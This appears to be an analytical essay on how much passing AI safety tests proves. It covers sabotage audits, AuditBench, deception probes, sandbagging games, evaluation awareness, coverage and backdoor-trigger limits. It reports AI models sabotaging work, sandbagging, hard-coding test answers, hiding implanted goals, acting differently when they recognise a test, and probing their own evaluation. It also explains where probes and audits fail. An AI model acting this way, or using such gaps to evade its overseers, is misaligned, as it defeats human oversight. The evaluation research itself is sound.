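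The most important limitation is that nobody trained the saboteurs to hide. All three sometimes committed sabotage that no honest mistake could explain. A saboteur that worked only slightly below its ability might leave no incriminating transcript, so auditors would have to look for a shortfall in its average performance. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Some revealed their goals in response to methods that may work only on models trained this way, although the audit probably didn't depend on those confessions.

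The experiment was harder than a real audit in one way, because the benign models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. Average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the production version of Sonnet 4.5. But Bowman had the advantage of knowing he was looking for sabotage, whereas in a real audit nobody knows what the fault is, or whether there is one.

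### Searching for an unknown fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this kind of search. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with one of 14 implanted behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder or a stronger method. Before this second round of training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts and models trained on documents on about 51%. After the stronger method, both rates were about 2% or less.

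The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model, usually had one extra tool, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and each tool got 16 runs on every model.

| Help available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
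| Alternative ways of prompting the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The training method made as much difference as the tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder method, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. On those hardest models, agents did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and the best tool raised their success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change a model's internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on models that had received the stronger training.

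These averages combine behaviours that agents nearly always found with others that they nearly always missed. With chat alone, they found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, they found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Evaluators who quote a sensitivity therefore have to specify the fault and how they looked for it.

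Suppose that every failed search had ended in a report that nothing was wrong, and that searches of safe models never raised an alarm. A clean result with chat alone would then lower a 20% estimate that a model is unsafe to about 14%. For the hardest models, where 22.2% of searches succeeded, the estimate would fall only to about 16%. These drops would be even smaller if searches of safe models sometimes raised false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't measure. Every one of its models has an implanted behaviour, and an agent isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

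A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent may never use the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, in which the model continues a text outside the chat format. A noisy tool can also take time away from better work. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as those without, and many tested ideas from the summaries.

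Even relevant evidence may not lead an agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. An interpretability tool, which identifies concepts in a model's internal states, picked out the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was directly relevant, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Anyone who evaluated the tool on its own would have counted its output as a success, just as anyone who checked Petri's individual notes would have thought it had caught all three saboteurs.

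Auditors can miss even a strong tendency if they never raise the right subject. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta that showed only when the topic came up. They told Petri to look for this kind of preference, but not which one. In the main experiments, Petri found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%, while AuditBench's investigator found them in 13% and 17%. In another experiment, Petri found the owl preference in only 20% of sessions, even though the model named the owl in 94% of its answers to questions about animal preferences.

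Talaei and colleagues raised these rates by amplifying the preference. They attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained the component to make the original imitate the suspect model. It was too small to learn every difference between the two models, so it learned mainly the strongest and most consistent one. The imitation showed the preference far more openly than the suspect model did, and Petri's detection rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. The method requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, and it may work less well on faults that involve many scattered changes. Before relying on it, an auditor would also want to know how often it makes a harmless model look biased.

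### When an activation probe finds nothing

A probe might detect a lie that reads like the truth, because it uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, researchers record activations while a model produces honest and deceptive text. They look for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for deception and low for honesty, and set a threshold that only a small share of honest text, often 1%, exceeds. A score below the threshold is called a clean reading.

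Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published some of the best-known probes in 2025. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on different material, including cases in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. A replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and once this was corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

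The corrected probe is still useful, but a clean reading from it is much weaker evidence than it was on the original figures, because the probe misses 27% of deceptive responses instead of 4%. If someone thought a response had a 20% chance of being deceptive, a clean reading would justify lowering that to about 1% on the original figures, but only to about 6% on the corrected ones.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive examples at a realistic threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified work. The probe caught 56.8% of the agent transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was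 set to flag 1%.

A bigger worry is that the model may be deceptive in a way that the probe's training didn't cover. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe that is nearly perfect on one dataset can do worse than chance on another, in which case a clean reading would be evidence of a lie. It describes Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On the part drawn from questions about hazardous knowledge, only one of the benchmark's probes detected the lies, and it had been trained on the benchmark itself.

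Such failures have several possible causes. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in a model's activations that carried information about deception, so a probe that reads one could miss deception that shows up along another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses evidence that probes can confuse lying with negation. Some "deception probes" learn only to detect false statements, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out, so they could miss a model that misleads its user without making any.

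Better training data has made probes more effective at detecting lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying, so the denials alone could not show which model had the goal. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, in a setting where earlier probes had been ineffective. If that performance carried over to a new model, a denial that the probe did not flag would lower a 20% estimate that the model was lying to about 1.5%.

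The probe's performance may not carry over to a new model. Most of the training transcripts are artificial, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are misleading but true. They also knew which model had the hidden goal because researchers had put it there. Evaluators of a new model could at least have it tell some known lies and check that the probe's score rises. If it doesn't, a low score on the real test doesn't show that the model is being honest.

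### The sandbagging games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and its collaborators tried several methods, including probes, for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two contests. In each, a red team made five models and a blue team had to find the ones that were sandbagging. The first contest was a trial with simple models. The blue team found one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

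In the final game, the red team tried to make the sandbaggers hard to identify. The two sandbaggers were Cedar, which underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak, which did so only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Each performed at least ten percentage points better on some task when given a secret password, which proved that it could do better. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, but Baobab and Maple had odd behaviours that might look suspicious.

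The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. It gave Oak, a sandbagger, and all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also cleared Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew, which were both benign. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required it to give a sandbagger at least 90% to win.

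| Method | Cedar, broad sandbagger | Oak, narrow sandbagger | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Aroused some suspicion | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Flagged after an 8-point gain | Scores often rose as much |
| Deception probes | High scores, but the team didn't trust them | No usable signal | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Caught | Not tried in time; gained about 35 points afterwards | Some gains of 10 points or more |
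| Training on a different task | Large gains | Missed | The trusted reference model improved too |

The transcripts failed as a test because Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The transcripts also made benign models look as if they were failing on purpose. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the weak reference model, which the blue team knew was benign, but with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate.

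If we apply the rule from Anthropic's audit to the first phase, the blue team's sensitivity is 1/2 and its false alarm rate is 4/5. A clean verdict would then be 2.5 times as likely for a sandbagging model as for one that wasn't sandbagging, so it would be evidence of sandbagging. With five models, much of this could be bad luck, but after 160 person-hours of work the blue team had not produced a verdict that anyone could rely on.

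The probes did better than the verdicts suggest. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, a pattern that was less robust in every other model. The blue team had tested its probes by telling each model to underperform and checking whether the scores rose. Oak's final-layer probe failed this test, so the team disregarded it. However, Baobab's double negatives falsely triggered its probe, and the team couldn't correct for this. Maple looked suspicious only because the team compared it with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and this false alarm disappeared when researchers later used a larger, more varied sample.

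Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. After training on a single correct answer, both sandbaggers performed at least as well on that task as they did with the password. Benign models sometimes improved too, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train it this way and use the new score. This requires correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research. Training on one task may also fail to carry over to another, as happened with Oak.

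### Do implanted faults resemble natural ones?

All of these experiments measured sensitivity on faults that researchers had implanted. Natural faults might have different causes and leave different traces, so a test that catches implanted faults could miss natural ones.

Implanted faults are probably easier to find than those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to implant a fault changes a small and readable part of a model's internal states, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to hide an ability behind a password may reveal it more readily than one that hides an ability without having been trained to.

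In other ways, a present-day model that sandbagged without being trained to might be easier to catch than Cedar or Oak. The red team trained both directly to underperform, so neither had to reason about whether to do it. A model without such training might have to work out a plan in its written reasoning, where evaluators could read it. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that Cedar had no real conception of itself as underperforming, which may have made it harder for probes to detect.

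Nobody can settle this from the behaviour of implanted models alone. AuditBench shows that the answer could matter a lot, because the same 14 behaviours in the same base model were more than twice as easy to find after one kind of training as after another. A natural fault would arise in a different way from either, and there is no particular reason to expect its detection rate to fall between those two.

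Positive controls are still worth having. If an audit misses unconcealed sabotage, evaluators have little reason to trust it to catch concealed sabotage. Passing the check is less conclusive than failing it, and sensitivity figures from implanted faults should have a wide margin of error.

Developers could also check their tests against faults that nobody planted. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had trouble staying within its authorised scope, so it is a natural positive control for tests of whether later models stay within theirs, as long as those tests weren't the ones that exposed the problem. If such a test misses the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a pass is very little evidence that its successor stays within scope.

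### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It lowers a test's sensitivity if an unsafe model behaves better when it recognises the test. If *a* is the probability that an unsafe model does so, then

sensitivity = *a* × (sensitivity when recognised) + (1 − *a*) × (sensitivity when unrecognised)

Peralice's results for Fable 5.2 give some idea of how large the effect can be. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time without a line labelling the task as a benchmark and 7% of the time with it. If an evaluator ran the task ten times and flagged any model that took the shortcut at least once, Fable 5.2 would pass 1.6% of the time without the label and 48% of the time with it, assuming the runs were independent. If a safe model never takes the shortcut, a pass would lower a 20% estimate that the model is unsafe to about 0.4% without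 the label and 11% with it.

The previous version took the shortcut more than half the time with or without the label, so the ten-run test would catch it more than 99.9% of the time either way. An evaluator who used that version as a positive control would conclude that the test was almost perfect and that the label didn't matter, and she would be badly wrong about Fable 5.2. Kaur makes the general point that the measured sensitivity is too high if the new model recognises the test and the control doesn't.

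These rates come from one tentative experiment, and a gap between tests and real work can also be in the opposite direction, as it was in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of transcripts in which it mentions recognising the test is only a rough guide to *a*. Evaluators can measure the effect on behaviour directly by making a test look more or less like real work and comparing the results, ideally on the model they intend to release. This would be especially useful for GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reported that it showed increased signs of test recognition.

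Sandbagging weakens capability tests in a similar way. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in 90% of capable models that don't hold back, but one capable model in ten holds back unnoticed. The sensitivity falls to 81%. If the test never flags a model that lacks the ability, the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.1 to 0.19, so the evidence is only about half as strong. Even if the test caught every capable model that didn't hold back, the ratio would only return to 0.1. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't lower it further, so evaluators would have to reduce the chance that a model could hold back unnoticed.

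## What the battery covers and what it leaves out

Coverage is the share of the relevant dangers, situations and behaviours that a test battery reaches. A test can be very sensitive to the faults it looks for and still have no chance of finding others. The sensitivity of the whole battery is therefore

coverage × sensitivity to the faults it covers

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that 60% of this chance comes from faults her battery tests for. If the battery catches 80% of those faults and never flags a safe model, its overall sensitivity is 48%, and a clean result lowers her estimate to about 11.5%. If the battery covered every fault at the same 80% rate, a clean result would lower her estimate to 4.8%. Even if she perfected every test she already has, a clean result would leave her estimate at about 9.1%, so she would have to test for other faults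 to lower it further.

The 60% is a judgement that combines three kinds of coverage. Coverage of dangers depends on whether the battery has a test for each threat model. Coverage of situations depends on whether the test inputs resemble what people will ask of the model, including people who want to misuse it. Coverage of the system depends on whether evaluators tested the product people will use, with its filters, tools and standing instructions, or only the bare model.

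Coverage of dangers can't be measured as a percentage, because nobody has a complete list of dangers. Evaluators can only check the battery against the threat models they have thought of, and a combined score makes even those gaps hard to see. According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore how severe the failures are. If a benchmark has 900 prompts about insults and 100 about explosives, a model that fails ten of the explosives prompts and nothing else scores 99%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) repeats earlier advice that benchmarks should have broad coverage and be presented as incomplete. A developer could show what is missing by listing, next to its results, the threat models it has no test for.

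### When passing would prove a program correct

Software engineers have studied coverage for decades. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when passing a set of tests would imply that a program is correct. Their answer was that it does when the rule for choosing the tests is both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if the program passes either all of the test sets it allows or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those test sets exposes the fault.

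If a rule is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one test set the rule allows is correct for every input. Since the rule is valid, a faulty program would fail at least one allowed test set. It would then fail every allowed test set, since the rule is reliable, so it could not have passed one.

Suppose a programmer wants to double a whole number but writes code that squares it. The program is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for everything else. The rule "test 0 and 2" is reliable but not valid, because the program passes the only test set it allows. "Test any two numbers" is valid, because it allows 3 and 5, but it isn't reliable, because it also allows 0 and 2. "Test any three different numbers" is both, since at least one of the three must give a wrong answer.

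That last rule works only because we already know what the mistake is. If the program doubled every number correctly except 1,000,003, three arbitrary numbers would almost certainly miss the fault. Any rule that lets testers skip an input can miss a fault that occurs only on that input. Testers can therefore use the theorem to prove a program correct only if they can test every input or show in advance which faults are possible.

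Elaine Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) lists properties that any sensible standard of adequate testing should have. Several of them limit what tests of one thing can show about another. Two programs that always give the same outputs may need different tests, because they may work in different ways. Tests that are adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts, and testing every part adequately may not be enough to test the whole.

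Tests of a whole AI product can miss a weakness in the model inside it, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. But testing a model and a search tool separately can't show what the model will do with a malicious web page the tool finds.

### Covering combinations

Many faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a chosen number of conditions without running every possible test. Consider three conditions with two options each, which can combine in eight ways. Four tests are enough to include every possible pair of options:

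| Test | Language | Conversation | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | One message | Off |
| 2 | English | Long | On |
| 3 | Welsh | One message | On |
| 4 | Welsh | Long | Off |

Test 4 can reveal that a model misbehaves in long Welsh conversations, but all four tests will miss the problem if it occurs only when search is also on. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two options each can combine in 1,024 ways, but six well-chosen tests include every pair.

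Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in several kinds of ordinary software and found none that needed more than six conditions. Nobody has established a similar limit for language models, and a user's message can vary in far more ways than the settings of a web browser.

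Language models also don't behave the same way every time, so evaluators need many trials of each combination. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 100. That comes to 1,800 trials for the six tests, compared with 307,200 for all 1,024 combinations.

### Testing without a specification

Goodenough and Gerhart assumed that testers could tell whether any given output was correct. With ordinary programs, testers can often check the output against a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI models don't have a full specification. Developers train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and then discover what they can do.

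Experts may not agree on the right answer. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated 360 replies from four models, because some prioritized safety and others prioritized cultural context or keeping the person engaged. A model could pass or fail such a test depending on who graded it.

Developers sometimes measure safety by refusals, but a refusal can be the wrong answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test but would not help the people who most needed it. Anthropic made this point in a research post on 13 November 2026, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests and having subject experts decide what an appropriate response would be.

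Some software testing methods still work without a full specification. Evaluators can specify a few things that a model must never do, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent, and test only those. They can also check whether a model's answers are consistent, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request should also refuse it in another language, in the past tense, in code or as part of a role-play. Kaur recommends reporting this consistency, because a model may have learned to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm.

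Measuring how much of the program the tests use is less helpful. Software engineers often track the share of a program's lines that their tests run, but almost any prompt makes a language model run the same code. Researchers have instead tried counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising this count tended to produce tests that were less natural and found fewer defects. A high count is therefore weak evidence that testing has been thorough.

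### How test inputs differ from real use

If a model passes every test, evaluators can put an upper bound on its failure rate, but only for inputs like those in the test. Kaur points out that a model could behave harmfully only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the model's real use. To apply the test result to real use, evaluators have to assume something about how real inputs differ from test inputs.

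For instance, they might assume that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use would then be at most ten times the rate in the test. The 520 clean AdvBench prompts, which gave an upper bound of 0.57%, would give a bound of 5.7% in use. If some kind of input is common in use and absent from the test, the test gives no bound on the failure rate in use.

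Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023. On a scale based on shared words, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. On a scale based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

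This gap is unsurprising, because the test is made of harmful requests and most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things. It would be more useful to know whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one a higher priority than expanding the existing benchmarks. Until one exists, developers can learn little about ordinary use from a clean AdvBench result, and they can't know how much they can learn from it about attacks.

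Conversation length is another difference. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that many tests of how models respond to distress consist of one message with an obvious warning sign, although sometimes the risk becomes apparent only when several signs come together. The paper describes a study of longer conversations in which models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had disclosed it several times, but 14% of their responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting.

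Models can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested open-source models with simulated users who kept pressing them. On the first turn, 85% to 100% of responses were safe, about the same as on single-message tests. In the longest conversations, the share fell as low as 15%. Other models may do better, but a single-message test could not have shown this decline.

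Anthropic's November post makes a similar argument. Business Standard describes its example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, and failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

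That rule makes longer tests stricter even if the model doesn't get worse. A model that responds appropriately 99% of the time, regardless of what came before, would get through 15 turns without a failure only 86% of the time. To find out whether the model does get worse as conversations get longer, evaluators also have to report the failure rate at each turn.

### Testing the product people use

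Evaluators usually test a model through its API, which lets other programs send it requests directly. Most people use a website or an app, which adds standing instructions, filters and tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of access for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without an account. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times in each of four setups, which produced 4,812 responses.

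| Share of answers that were correct | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Turning on search made the largest difference, lowering the API's SafetyBench score by about eight percentage points. The website scored slightly lower than the API without search but higher with it, so a developer couldn't estimate the website's score by subtracting a few points from the API's. Since search changed these scores, it could also change the results of tests that matter more, though multiple-choice scores don't show that one setup is more dangerous than another.

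Some of the variation was random. Depending on the setup, the model's answers to between 6.4% and 21.2% of questions changed across three runs. Answers from the API and the website differed from each other 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from the less consistent of the two. An evaluator who asked each question once in each place would therefore mistake much of this randomness for a difference between the API and the website.

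The API and the website also cited mostly different web pages, with an average overlap of only about 4% per question. This matters for tests of malicious instructions planted in web pages, because a model can be misled only by pages it reads.

There were only six refusals, spread across four questions, and none of those questions got a refusal every time. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a protection is useless if people can get around it by asking again. Six is too few to show how often that would work, but the concern is reasonable. If a model answered a dangerous request one time in three, someone who asked three times would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one answer.

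In its guidance on building evaluations, Anthropic advises evaluators to match their access to a model, and the environment they test it in, to the risk they are making claims about. Doing this can be dangerous. Ryan reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. The pause was probably sensible, but it leaves less evidence about how the models behave online, where many people will use them.

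The product may also change after the tests. Lee and colleagues note that many applications rely on models that another company can update without notice, so the system that passed may not be the one people use a month later. In such cases, a passing result needs an expiry date or a rule that any update triggers new tests.

Even a realistic test can miss behaviour that nobody scores. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models tried to obtain information about the evaluation itself, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. A score that counted only solved problems would not have recorded the attempt.

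### Estimating the faults nobody has found

Evaluators can't list the failures they haven't seen, but they can sometimes estimate how often new ones will turn up. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey insects in a forest. If nearly every species in the sample has turned up many times, they have probably found most of the common ones, but if many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed many others.

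The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. After *n* independent observations, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / *n*

Suppose a red team holds 2,000 separate conversations with a model and finds 30 kinds of failure, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. If the model then had a million similar conversations in a day, about 6,000 of them would show a kind of failure the red team never saw.

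The formula works because the chance of seeing a kind of failure exactly once is closely related to the chance of first seeing it in the next conversation. If a kind of failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* conversations is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The chance of missing it in all *n* conversations and then seeing it in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, the first probability divided by *n* is almost the same as the second. Adding up over all the kinds gives the formula, which doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or how rare each one is.

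A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds of failure the tests missed. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 12 kinds appeared once and six appeared twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6), or 12 more kinds. The estimate tends to be a lower limit, because the data contain almost no information about extremely rare kinds.

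Marcel Böhme applied these methods to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He studied fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzers may run for days without finding a bug, so Böhme also counted harmless discoveries, such as new paths through the code. If every new bug would also count as a discovery, the chance of finding a new bug can't be higher than the chance of making any new discovery. AI evaluators could similarly count minor or odd behaviours. Among models that have shown no serious failures, the upper limit on the chance of a new one would be much higher for a model that still does something new in one conversation out of 50 than for one that hasn't done anything new for thousands of conversations.

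The estimates assume that the tested conversations are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Skilled attackers break this assumption whenever they follow up a promising lead. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs and found that the standard formulas substantially underestimated the remaining risk. Evaluators would probably get better estimates from random samples of realistic use than from red-team records.

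How evaluators sort failures also affects the estimate. If they group the 30 kinds of failure into three broad categories, no category will have appeared only once, and the estimated chance of a new kind of failure drops to zero, even though the evidence is the same. They should settle the categories before looking at the results. Even a good estimate gives a rude remark and help with a weapon the same weight, and it leaves out any kind of failure the graders can't recognise.

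### A trigger that the tests never meet

Two theoretical papers from February 2026 examine what evaluators can learn if a model hides its bad behaviour. Both concern black-box testing, in which evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an unsafe model that misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. The first result relies on these premises:

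- On inputs without the trigger, the unsafe model's outputs are exactly like those of a safe model.
- The trigger appears in a small share *e* of test inputs and a larger share *d* of inputs in real use.
- The evaluator picks *m* test inputs at random and has no examples of real use.

The safe model and the unsafe one produce indistinguishable records until a test input contains the trigger. If a fraction *e* of test inputs contain the trigger, the chance that none of *m* tests contains it is (1 − *e*)^*m*. When *m* × *e* is small, the chance that at least one does is approximately *m* × *e*. If the trigger appears in one test input in a million and the evaluator runs 100,000 tests, that chance is about 9.5%. A clean result would then lower a 20% estimated probability that the model is unsafe only to about 18.4%. The evaluator would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of including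 the trigger.

Srivastava turns this into a limit on how well anyone can estimate the harm in real use. If *L* is the extra harm that a trigger causes, measured from 0 to 1, then for at least one of the two models the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

(*d* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *e*)^*m*

If 1% of real inputs contain the trigger and the trigger always causes harm, the unsafe model causes harm 1% of the time. After 100,000 tests, the evaluator's estimate would still be off by at least 0.23 percentage points on average for one of the models, however she analysed the results.

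Most of this comes from the gap between *e* and *d*. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. The developers can solve that problem by testing the car in snow, without looking inside its software. If the trigger appeared in 1% of test inputs as well as 1% of real ones, about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of including it at least once. The first theorem is therefore mainly a warning about which situations the tests cover, and it applies in full only when evaluators can't guess what the trigger might be.

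Srivastava's second result covers a skilled evaluator, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers rather than at random. The triggers in this model are scattered over the possible inputs as if by chance, so the earlier answers don't help her decide what to try next. Her chance of finding a trigger in *m* tries is still at most *m* × *e*.

But scattering the triggers also makes them as rare in real use, on average, as they are in the tests, so the harm that the evaluator can't detect is very small per input. If one input in a million is a trigger, a service that handles a million requests a day would receive about one trigger a day. That rate would be tolerable if triggers only produced rude answers, but alarming if each could cause a catastrophe.

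Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find. The model contains a hidden lock and misbehaves only when an input includes the matching key. Someone with secret information can produce unlimited keys, but an evaluator without it would have to break the encryption to find one. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the evaluator can't run the lock's calculation, since otherwise she could pick a key and work out the input that it fits. Such triggers are a serious concern if an insider or an attacker might have tampered with the model. They are much less relevant to accidental faults, and Srivastava says the results don't imply that typical models have them.

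The premise that the unsafe model looks perfectly safe without its trigger is also a strong one. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's blind audit mentioned a hidden goal in its private reasoning while giving an acceptable answer. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may therefore find evidence of a fault even when the fault does no harm.

Looking at the model's internal states could avoid the problem of waiting for a trigger to cause visible harm. If a probe can recognise the hidden state, and evaluators know how often it makes mistakes, they can estimate how common the state is in a sample of real use:

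(share of inputs flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If a probe catches 73.2% of cases, has a false alarm rate of 1%, and flags 3% of real conversations, then about 2.8% of all real conversations involve the hidden state. Srivastava also calculates how many samples it would take to estimate the total harm this way, but the correction for the probe's mistakes is right only in special cases, so those numbers aren't reliable. The method also needs samples of real use, and developers may have few or none before release. They could get some by releasing the model to a small group first.

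### A model that behaves well whenever it is tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether good behaviour in tests can prove that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended rules and goals in every situation. The argument also has three main premises:

- Any set of tests covers a finite number of interactions, and the evaluator sees only the model's behaviour in them.
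- The model can pick up on signs that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour.
- The possible models include some that behave exactly like an aligned model in the tests and differently elsewhere.

Perfect test results rule out models that would have failed, but they can't show that a model is aligned, because some of the models that would pass may be unsafe. The number of tests is finite, so a model might misbehave on an input that nobody tried. If it can recognise tests, it might even respond badly in real use to a message it handled well in a test.

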